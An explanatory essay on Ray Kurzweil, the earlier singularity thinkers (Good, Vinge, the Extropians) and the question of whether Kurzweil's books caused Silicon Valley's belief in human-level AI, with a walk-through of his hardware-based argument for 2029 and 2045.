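# Ray Kurzweil, the singularity movement and Silicon Valley's belief in human-level AI

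## The singularity and the people who expected it

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast for people to follow or foresee. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous in a series of books, starting in the late 1990s, which argued that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. A hopeful movement formed around the idea, strongest in Silicon Valley, with its own conferences, a school and rich patrons. Did Kurzweil and this movement give the technology elite (founders, chief executives, major investors and leading researchers) their belief in human-level AI, and did they do it without help from the people who warned that such AI would be dangerous? The influence of the two groups is hard to separate, because the people who gave the warnings came from the same mailing lists as the enthusiasts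 and for years shared a conference with them.

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Someone can believe in AGI without expecting a singularity, for example if they think machines will reach the level of a competent engineer and then improve slowly. But most accounts of the singularity require something like AGI first. Founders and investors could therefore have picked up a belief in AGI from the singularity literature, among other sources.

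### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Most later writers repeat an argument from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war. He held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he published it (History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the first machine was docile enough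 to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument is conditional and does not depend on any trend. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but the error does not affect his reasoning about what would happen next. He was not quite the first to think along these lines. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, Muehlhauser (2012) notes that Turing in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Muehlhauser also finds the intelligence explosion in a paper Good wrote in 1959. Good opened the 1965 paper hopefully, declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, but he also included the proviso that it be docile.

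Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its present name. He had talked about a "singularity" since the 1980s, and in March 1993 he set out the idea for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making the same thirty-year forecast for three decades. Vinge saw four ways it might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks and their users might do so together; people might become superhuman by linking closely with computers; or biologists might improve the human brain. All but the biological route depended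 on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates largely on how steadily hardware had improved over the preceding decades.

Vinge, however, used "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. He described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". People forecast the future by assuming that minds like their own will make the decisions in it, and a world run by much greater minds breaks that assumption. Vinge knew that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word before him, in a conversation about ever faster technological progress. But he thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Five years later, Vinge (1998) complained in *Singularity*, a reply to commentators, that discussions of his work kept spreading to quite different subjects. He reduced his argument to two claims: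 that superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that the progress it made would be harder to understand than any in the past.

Vinge thought human extinction was possible, doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman mind confined, and expected competition between countries and firms to defeat any ban. He also described how his forecast might fail. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most people assumed, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because chip design would become too complex for anyone to automate, and nothing would ever "wake up".

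Kurzweil used the word in a sense closer to von Neumann's. In a 2001 article, which Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* quotes, he wrote that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence within a few decades and that the resulting change would be "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He based this on the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. He expected biological and non-biological intelligence to merge, so that people would become part of what came next, whereas Good's machine leaves people behind and Vinge's is beyond their understanding. He later dated the singularity to about 2045.

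Many people read these as three versions of one story. Yudkowsky (2007), a self-taught AI theorist who appears on both the hopeful and the worried side of this history, objected and sorted them into schools: "accelerating change" for Kurzweil, "event horizon" for Vinge and "intelligence explosion" for Good and himself. He argued that the positions support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. Vinge's position rules this out because it holds that nobody can predict what a greater mind will do. Good's position also rules it out, because progress would no longer follow the old curve once machines were doing the designing.

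The distinction helps somewhat in tracing who influenced whom. A founder who talks about smooth exponential curves and fixed dates has probably encountered Kurzweil's version, directly or indirectly. Talk of machines that redesign themselves suggests the influence of Good, whose argument the people worried about AI adopted. This is weak evidence, because Kurzweil also wrote about self-improving machines.

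### The movement before Kurzweil's 2005 book

Kurzweil published his best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near*, in 2005. By then the people who expected a singularity had been meeting, mostly online, for more than a decade. Most were transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, including ageing and death. The philosopher Max More gave "transhumanism" its modern definition in 1990, according to *Lexicon of Terms*, the transhumanists' glossary of their own coinages. More also led the Extropians, the liveliest transhumanist group of the 1990s. They named themselves after "extropy", which they wanted to increase and which More (1998) defined in *The Extropian Principles* as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement.

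The glossary's entries give a fair idea of what interested them. They cover freezing the dead for later revival, copying minds into computers, molecular machines and privacy through encryption. The glossary credits one term for digital cash to a November 1992 message on the Extropians' email list. It also includes "singularitarian", which an Extropian with the pen name Mark Plus coined in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Nine years later, Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) redefined a singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", so belief alone was no longer enough. He traced the outlook to transhumanism and Extropianism, and insisted that nobody had authority over singularitarians, not even himself, Vinge or the Singularity Institute, which he had just helped to start.

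Before Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, these early singularitarians were already as hopeful as he was and already expected the singularity soon. The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* anticipated lives as long as anyone wanted and an end to pain and suffering, and reported that believers expected the singularity between the time of writing and about 2030.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the singularity, because he thought conversations about the idea wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. Thirteen did so, Vinge answered them, and the debate continued on the Extropians' mailing list for two weeks in September (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). The novelist David Brin placed the singularity in a long line of human dreams of transcendence, but said he thought it highly likely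 anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that the word combined very fast progress, superintelligence and unpredictability. He thought including unpredictability in the definition did harm, because if nothing can be known about the world after a singularity, nobody has grounds for trying to steer towards a good one.

Hanson's invitation list included Good himself, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, but not Kurzweil. The list is limited evidence, since Hanson did not explain his choices and an invitation does not prove that the guest believed in the singularity. Still, in 1998 Hanson could invite much of the field to a serious debate about the singularity and leave Kurzweil out.

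Some engineers, too, took thinking machines seriously before Kurzweil published his forecasts for 2029. Vinge reports on a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants generally agreed that minds could exist in something other than biology, and most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. The group was self-selected, and matching the brain's hardware is much less than achieving AGI, but the workshop shows that some technical people already held related beliefs by 1992.

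By April 2005, some months before Kurzweil's book came out, *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) had already traced the movement's roots back to prehistoric burials. Kurzweil came rather late to the term "singularity". His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, mentions the "Technological Singularity" in a single footnote, according to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

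Kurzweil was not the first to promote the singularity, but he soon became better known for it than anyone else. Some earlier advocates disliked this. As early as March 2000, a letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, which Yudkowsky (2001) later reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?*, protested that "the rushing pace of change" was not the historical meaning of the word, even if people now often used it that way. In 2010 James Hughes, a sociologist and leading transhumanist, told the *New York Times* that some people thought Kurzweil had "hijacked" the term. Hughes was reporting other people's complaint, and it is unclear how many shared it. The complaint is evidence that Kurzweil did not found the movement, since he could not have hijacked something he started. It also suggests that by 2010 the public knew the singularity mainly as his. The Canadian magazine Maisonneuve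 (2010) supposed that any reader who had heard of the singularity had probably heard of it in connection with Kurzweil.

### Kurzweil, the institute and the university

Kurzweil is an inventor who began writing books about the future of AI. In 2012, at 64, he went to work for Google.

Kurzweil first became known for machines that people could buy. He graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1970. His father, a conductor and music teacher who had fled Austria in 1938, died of a heart attack that year at 57. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) says that Kurzweil, in mourning, thought about how to bring the dead back to life, an interest he never lost. In 1976 he presented a reading machine for the blind, which scanned a printed page, recognized the letters in almost any typeface and spoke the words aloud. The musician Stevie Wonder bought one, and their friendship led Kurzweil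 to found a maker of electronic keyboards that could imitate a grand piano. His father had told him years earlier that he would one day make music with computers. Kurzweil's first book on AI, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, followed in 1990. Unlike Good and Vinge, he had already sold executives products that did things computers had not done before when he began telling them what computers would do next.

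Yudkowsky and two supporters started the nonprofit Singularity Institute in July 2000, the date given in *The Plan to Singularity*. It set out to bring about the singularity but soon turned to the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Singularity University is a school for entrepreneurs and executives that Kurzweil set up in 2008 with Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize competitions. Ismael (2010) wrote in *The New York Times explained*, a post on the school's own blog, that its aim was to use accelerating technologies to address global problems.

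People often confused Singularity University with the Singularity Institute. They had similar names, both operated in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Kurzweil, who co-founded the university, also helped launch the institute's yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. This confusion can distort accounts of who influenced whom. An investor who remembers getting interested in AI at "the singularity conference" may sound like a product of Kurzweil's movement, but the institute that hosted it was the first organization devoted to AI risk.

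### Timeline, 1965 to 2013

- **1965:** Good publishes the argument for an intelligence explosion.
- **1990:** More defines transhumanism. Kurzweil publishes *The Age of Intelligent Machines*.
- **1991:** Mark Plus coins "singularitarian".
- **1993:** Vinge presents *The Coming Technological Singularity*.
- **1998:** Hanson organizes the debate on Vinge's idea.
- **1999:** Kurzweil publishes *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.
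- **2000:** Yudkowsky redefines "singularitarian" and helps to start the Singularity Institute.
- **2005:** Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*.
- **2006:** The institute holds the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University.
- **2008:** Kurzweil and Diamandis set up Singularity University, which opens the next year at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley.
- **2012:** The institute runs its last Summit. Kurzweil joins Google.
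- **2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.

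## What it would take for Kurzweil to be the source of a belief in AGI

The claim that Kurzweil gave the technology elite their belief in AGI is causal, and nobody can test it without first defining two terms. "Belief in AGI" covers several different beliefs, and people use "source" both for a book that changed their lives and for one that gave them a good phrase.

### Four beliefs

A person who believes in AGI may hold any of the following:

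1. AGI is possible.
2. AGI will come within a stated number of decades.
3. AGI matters more than other technologies.
4. AGI is worth one's own money or career.

A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. An engineer can think that nothing in physics forbids a thinking machine and still expect none for three centuries. A philosopher can hold that AGI would be the most important invention ever and give no date for it. An investor may put money into an AI company while giving AGI only a 5% chance, because the return would be enormous. So if a founder took the date 2029 from Kurzweil, that alone doesn't explain why they then spent ten years on AI.

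Accounts of Silicon Valley often fail to distinguish between such beliefs. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents work by the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres on how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. They trace much of the motive to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven outlooks, including transhumanism and singularitarianism. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, objects that Torres writes as if everyone who holds one of these ideas holds all the rest, when some people worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also distinguishes what people believe from the assumptions behind the conversations they join. A founder can argue about whether AGI will come in 2029 or 2045 without having a settled view on whether it will come.

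Of the four beliefs, Kurzweil is a likelier source for the second than for the first, which Turing, Good and others had held long before him. Kurzweil gave a year for his forecast, though Vinge had also put dates on his.

### Kinds of source

A contributing source strengthened a belief. A necessary source is one without which the belief would not have formed, and a sufficient source would have produced it alone. Almost no book is a sufficient source of a belief, because readers' schooling, tastes and friends also influence what they conclude from it.

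A book can still be a cause. In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) describes experts who decide that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know that the house could have burned without it if, say, someone had knocked over a lighted oil stove, and that the short circuit would not have started the fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. They mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the fire, and that no other sufficient set was present that day. Kurzweil's book could play the same role for a reader who already has a computing degree and some savings.

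Whether a source was necessary also depends on whose belief it is. A particular reader might never have taken AGI seriously without Kurzweil, while the technology elite as a whole might have come to do so anyway through Vinge, Moravec or science fiction.

Some books change how people talk without changing what they believe. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) reports on interviews with twenty AI researchers in Britain about what they read for pleasure. One, who worked on network technology, said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* gave the team no research ideas but made them think about a cooler interface. Another said that Isaac Asimov's robot stories were largely why they wanted to specialise in cognitive robotics. Asimov was a contributing source of something like the fourth belief, while Gibson affected only the style of work already under way.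 Twenty interviews are too few to show how common either effect is. Dillon warns that claims of direct influence are rarer than people suppose and often turn out to be apocryphal. The usual example is the communications satellite, which people credit to Arthur C. Clarke's fiction, although he proposed it in a letter to the magazine *Wireless World*.

Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence still. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, as placing humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that we are now in it. Either could have picked up the word from Vinge, a novel or the newspapers. The psychologist B. F. Skinner set a suitable standard for proving literary borrowing, in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior* (2025). It requires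 finding a similar passage in a work the author could have read, and then showing that the author was unlikely to have written their own passage for other reasons. The second condition is hard to meet here, because by 2026 people had many other reasons to say "singularity".

A book that confirms what its reader already thought is harder to classify. If the reader was just as sure before reading it, the book contributed nothing. But if a reader who already thought AGI would come some day finishes the book expecting it by 2029, Kurzweil contributed to the belief about the date.

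### The argument in five premises

With these terms fixed, the case for Kurzweil's influence runs as follows.

Premise 1: Kurzweil's books gave a reasoned, dated case for AGI.

Premise 2: Tech elites met that case.

Premise 3: Meeting it formed or strengthened their belief, and did not merely attract people who already believed.

Premise 4: They met it without the help of AI-risk organizations.

Premise 5: The belief was strong enough to move money or careers.

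Conclusion: Kurzweil was, independently of AI-risk organizations, a contributing source of a belief in AGI on which tech elites acted.

The conclusion is modest, because all five premises could be true of people who would have come to believe in AGI anyway. But premises 2 to 5 must all be true of the same people. The argument would fail if one founder read Kurzweil, a second changed their mind at a conference and a third spent the money.

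Premise 1 would fail if the books contained only prophecy, or if their date were for something short of AGI. A wrong forecast or poor reasoning would not be enough to make it fail, since bad arguments persuade people too. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the book bases its date for the singularity largely on extrapolation from hardware, and predicts that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell the machine from a person in conversation. A critic could attack the premise by arguing that passing this test takes less than doing practically any cognitive task.

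To refute premise 2 for a particular founder, one would have to show that the founder never encountered Kurzweil's argument, or encountered it only after acting. This is difficult because people rarely keep complete records of what they read and when. Hearing the argument second-hand, through a magazine or a friend, also counts as encountering it and is even less likely to leave a record.

Premise 3 is the hardest to establish. A dated document in which a founder states the same belief, just as firmly, before meeting Kurzweil's work would refute it. Without one, selection can't be distinguished from influence. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved a similar result for friends who behave alike. Suppose Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him. Or a shared thrill-seeking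 temperament may have led them both to love roller coasters, become friends through that interest, and jump. Or the bridge may be collapsing, which gives them both a reason to jump. In the second case, Joey's jump is evidence of his temperament, their friendship suggests that Ian shares it, and that temperament makes Ian more likely to jump. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's even if Joey has no influence on him. If nobody can observe the temperament, no amount of data about friendships and jumps can separate influence from shared temperament without strong further assumptions.

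Readers choose books much as people choose friends. Someone who likes computers and grand ideas is more likely to buy *The Singularity Is Near* and more likely to believe in AGI, whether or not the book influences them. Shalizi and Thomas describe two ways to separate influence from this kind of selection, and both apply here. One is to observe the part of the hidden trait that drives the behaviour, which here means finding out what the reader believed beforehand. The other is to observe what created the tie, which here means finding out why the person read the book. A student who read Kurzweil because a teacher assigned him is better evidence of influence than a reader who sought him out.

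Premise 4 would fail for a founder who first encountered Kurzweil's case at a Singularity Summit or through the Singularity Institute's writers. The institute did not exist until July 2000, so it could not have helped convert anyone whom *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded in 1999, but it could have influenced later conversions. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* contains the rival claim that the people most vocal about the existential risks of AGI have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. If that is true, some founders may have learned from the warnings how powerful AGI would be, and an account that credits Kurzweil with their belief would wrongly credit him with the Singularity Institute's influence.

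Premise 5 would fail if the supposed believers didn't change how they spent their money or their working lives. It would also fail if they did change, but for a reason that would have been enough without the belief, such as a large salary. Praising Kurzweil at a conference is weak evidence for the premise, because a speaker can do it without making any such change.

### Two invented founders

Ruth reads Kurzweil at 20 and is impressed. She goes to work on payment software. Ten years later she sees neural networks do things she had thought were far off, and leaves to start an AI company.

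Paul has wanted to build thinking machines since he was a child. He makes a fortune in something else, meets Kurzweil in middle age, likes him and funds his research.

Premise 3 fails for Paul on three of the four beliefs, although he looks like the better example of Kurzweil's influence because there is a cheque with Kurzweil's name on it. He already thought AGI was possible, important and worth his effort, which is probably why he wanted to meet Kurzweil. At most, he took his date for AGI from Kurzweil. Larry Page, the Google co-founder, may also have held such beliefs before he met Kurzweil. Diamandis says in Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* that he introduced them.

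Ruth is the more promising case, although she waited a decade. Kurzweil may well have given her the first three beliefs. He was not a sufficient source of the fourth, since she read him and went into payments, but he could still have contributed to it. If she had learned from the book to expect such results around that time, she may have recognised them as the start of something when her colleagues saw a clever trick. If colleagues who had never opened Kurzweil left for AI at the same rate after seeing the same results, her move was probably due to the neural networks. If she moved two years before everyone else, it is more likely that the book contributed. Her own explanation would also help, if there is some way to judge how far to trust it.

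### Weighing testimony

In *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a critique of how intellectual historians trace influences, Hyrkkänen concludes that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. That seems right for most founders if proof means excluding every other explanation. But evidence can still make influence more or less probable, and a calculation in which all the numbers are invented illustrates by how much.

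This example assumes a 30% chance that Kurzweil was a given founder's main source, meaning the one that contributed most. The founder then says in an interview that he was. The example also assumes that 60% of founders who owe their belief mainly to Kurzweil would say so, four times the 15% of others who would say so out of politeness or because a famous book makes a good story. Among 1,000 such founders, 300 owe their belief mainly to Kurzweil, and 180 of them say so. Of the remaining 700, 105 also say so. Of the 285 founders who credit Kurzweil, 180, or about 63%, are right.

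The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by four gives 12 to 7, which is a probability of 12 out of 19, or about 63%.

Now suppose that the only witness is the founder's brother, who recalls the story twenty years later, and that he is only twice as likely to tell it if it is true as if it is false. The odds that Kurzweil was the main source rise to 6 to 7, or about 46%, which is still less likely than not.

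Some experimental evidence supports ranking the founder above the brother. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, then say how much each feature had counted. For homes, their answers matched their choices very closely, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86; for films the average was 0.57. Observers who saw all the same choices and were paid for accuracy did worse than the people who had made them. But these participants were explaining choices they had just made, from a short list of features, which is much easier than a founder explaining a conviction from student days. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* reviews older work on introspection and notes that people are wrong more often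 about why they think something than about what they think, especially when the cause lies far back in time.

Memories of past beliefs also drift towards present ones. *Learning from the past?* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which Germans answered questions about the pandemic in 2020 and again at the end of 2022, when they also tried to recall their first answers. Vaccinated people tended to overestimate how much risk they had seen and how far they had trusted science, while unvaccinated people tended to underestimate both. The distortion was greatest among people for whom vaccination had become part of their identity. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* (Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect within weeks of the 2024 American election. Harris voters remembered predicting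 a less fair election than they had, and Trump voters a fairer one. Someone who now runs an AI company has an obvious motive to remember having always expected AGI, so an email or blog post from the time is better evidence than the founder's own recollection.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If that figure is 10% instead of 30%, the founder's testimony raises the chance only to about 31%. Starting from 30%, multiplying the founder's factor of four by the brother's factor of two would give 77%, but only if the brother knows the story independently. If he heard it from the founder, his testimony adds almost nothing.

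### Looking only at people who succeeded

Even perfect testimony from famous founders could mislead, because of who gets interviewed. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) distinguish two biases. Writers look at successes and ignore failures, and they also choose a feature that makes a good story and cases that have it. In an invented example, four of the five chosen successes share a feature, but only six of all seventeen successes have it, and it is more common among the failures.

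Lifchits and colleagues also tested how strongly such examples affect people. Some participants saw five billion-dollar start-ups with founders who had all graduated from college, while others saw the same five firms with co-founders who had all dropped out. The researchers then asked them to bet, with real money at stake, on whether a graduate's or a dropout's company was more likely to reach a billion dollars. People who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout, although the researchers had made them acknowledge that the examples were one-sided. Many then wrote a causal explanation that nobody had given them.

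A list of people Kurzweil convinced can show that he influenced some individuals, but not that he influenced the technology elite as a group. Such a list might begin with Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, AI researchers who trace their interest to his books. It would leave out any reader who was just as convinced in 1999 but whose AI company went bankrupt in 2003, any reader who concluded that the future lay in nanotechnology, and everyone who built AI without having heard of him. To show that he influenced the group, one would need to know how common his readers are among comparable people who do not believe in AGI. If 40% of the founders of AI companies and 40% of the founders of database companies had read him, reading him would not help explain who went into AI.

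## Kurzweil's argument for human-level AI by 2029

Premise 1 is that Kurzweil's books gave a reasoned case for AGI with a predicted date. It is the easiest of the five premises to check, because the books are public and Kurzweil often gives numbers. But he made the case in five books over 34 years, and a founder who read only the first would not have found a specific year for AGI.

### What each book added

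Kurzweil took up forecasting to help him sell inventions. In the 1970s, as Kurzweil (2005) recalls in *The Singularity Is Near*, he realized that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, even when engineers can get them to work. He began to model how fast processors, memory and communications improved, so that he could design a product around the parts that would be on sale when he finished it. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) extended these models to the 1990s and 2000s. At the end of the book, he predicted that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence sometime in the first half of the twenty-first century, and he found it hard to look beyond that.

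*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) introduced the law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil had developed from data he gathered during the 1990s. The book has separate chapters of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the raw processing power of a human brain by 2019 and that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains the fullest version of the argument. Kurzweil added a date for the singularity, 2045, along with a long chapter on how to copy the brain's software and replies to fourteen kinds of criticism, including those from theism and holism. Much of the book has little to do with AI, and a reader could easily finish it convinced about ageing but not about AI. Kurzweil wrote at length about genetics and nanotechnology, and discussed the dangers of both and of AI. He expected technology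 to deliver almost all the magic in the Harry Potter stories within a few decades. He also divided the history of the universe into six epochs, from physics and chemistry to a last epoch in which intelligence saturates all matter.

In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil proposed that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most of our higher thinking, is a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognizers. The lowest might detect the crossbar of a letter A, while higher ones recognize the letter, then the word, and eventually irony. He thought they all worked in much the same way, so engineers would need to copy only one method and repeat it. He pointed out that his own speech-recognition software already used a similar method.

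In the fifth book, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates, 2029 and 2045, and updated the figures. He also gave a new account of where the software was coming from, which matters for judging the earlier books.

### From cheap computing to human-level AI

Kurzweil doesn't set out his case as a numbered argument, but it goes roughly as follows:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially, and it continues to do so when one technology replaces another.
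2. The human brain performs a number of calculations per second that researchers can estimate.
3. Cheap hardware will reach that number in the early 2020s.
4. Brain research and learning algorithms will supply the software a few years later.
5. A machine will therefore match human intelligence by 2029.
6. Hardware will go on improving, and by 2045 the change will be large enough to count as a singularity.

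Moore's law supports only part of the first claim, because it concerns transistors on a chip. Kurzweil counted integrated circuits as the fifth in a series of computing technologies, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. As each of the first four reached its limits, the next replaced it, so computing per dollar kept rising. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next.

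He explained the growth with a small mathematical model in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. Let V be the computing power that a given sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. Better knowledge makes better computers, and better computers help people to add to their knowledge:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so its growth is exponential, and the solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). As computers become more useful, the industry spends more on improving them, so Kurzweil then multiplied the growth rate by a spending term that itself grows exponentially. The result is a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. He found the same pattern in his data, with computing power doubling every three years early in the twentieth century,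 every two years in the middle of it, and every year by 2005.

The model assumes that each unit of computing adds knowledge at a constant rate, however much people already know. If the easy discoveries come first, and the growth rate of knowledge is proportional only to the square root of existing knowledge, W, then W increases with the square of time rather than exponentially. The appendix covers the opposite case, in which the growth rate rises faster than knowledge itself and knowledge becomes infinite on a particular date. Kurzweil doubted this case because matter and energy are finite. He did not work through the case of diminishing returns. His evidence for the law is therefore the historical record, and the equations offer a possible explanation of it.

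Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power in two ways. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he counted connections. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons, all working at once at some 200 calculations per second each, which gives a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ (20 million billion) calculations per second. In the 2005 book, he scaled up from the computing power needed to reproduce a small part of the brain. One group had modelled the regions that locate sounds. Matching human performance took about 10¹¹ calculations per second, and these regions hold at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which suggests roughly 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum gave 10¹⁵. Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

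He thought that copying a particular person might take 10¹⁹, because the simulation would have to reproduce the behaviour of individual neurons, but that the lower figure would be enough to match human abilities in general. But both his examples were parts of the brain that researchers already understood well enough to copy, and those may be the simple parts.

Kurzweil then derived the hardware date from a curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines. It gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). That is about one calculation every 28 hours for 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second for 2000. The curve reaches 10¹⁶ a second around 2023. In the main text, Kurzweil read 2025 off a chart, then revised it to about 2020, arguing that engineers could use specialized chips and the idle time of computers on the internet.

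The software was harder to forecast than the hardware. Kurzweil conceded that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and in Edge's *The Singularity* he described software as the more controversial half of his forecast. In 2005 he argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of scan databases were doubling every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. By then, researchers had simulated a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected them to understand all of the regions within two decades and to have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Allowing a few more years to combine the hardware and software puts human-level AI at the end of the 2020s.

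Software is the weakest part of the argument. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so nothing in the argument shows that the two would arrive together. A database can double in size every year without anyone's understanding doubling. The 2029 date is the hardware date plus an allowance of about ten years, and Kurzweil's figures determine only the hardware date.

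Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 starts with the computing capacity of the whole human race, which he put at 10²⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people. In the early 2030s, he reckoned, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. One year's new machines would then equal all living human brains. By the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, and a year's production would exceed present human intelligence a billion times over, which he called the singularity. AI Impacts reasonably asks why the change should become profound at a billion times human capacity and not at one or a thousand. The curve in the appendix also puts the $1,000 machine that equals the human race at around 2049, a few years later than the main text does. The 2045 date is less precise than the 2029 one, which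 wasn't very precise either.

### Why large errors hardly moved the date

At a panel discussion in 2000, the critic Edward Rothstein told Kurzweil that the first part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had convinced him to rethink the nature of technological change, but that he suspected the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil supposed. *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) records Kurzweil's reply that this made little difference. Being off by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six.

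If computing power doubles every year, ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. So if an estimate of the brain's computing power is 1,000 times too low, the hardware arrives about ten years late, in 2033 instead of 2023. The delay is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed to make up the error. Kurzweil's estimates of the delay are a little shorter than a constant one-year doubling time gives, probably because he expected the doubling time to fall.

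| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Doublings needed | Delay, doubling every 12 months | Delay, doubling every 16 months | Delay, doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 1 million | 20 | 20 years | 27 years | 40 years |
| 1 billion | 30 | 30 years | 40 years | 60 years |

Engineers had good reasons to find this persuasive. They had planned products around Moore's law for years, so they could follow the first step without accepting anything exotic. They also routinely make estimates that they trust only to the nearest power of ten, and Kurzweil's conclusion seemed to hold despite errors of that size. A sceptic who said that the brain was far more complicated than Kurzweil thought had to say how much more, and even a very high estimate put AGI within the lifetime of many readers.

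Kurzweil thought sensible people disagreed with him because most forecasters, scientists included, extend the present rate of change in a straight line, a habit he called the "intuitive linear" view. His best example was the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it and thought the rest would take a century or more. But if the amount sequenced doubles each year, the whole genome takes between thirteen and fourteen years. An engineer who had watched the project finish on time could suspect that AI experts were making the same mistake.

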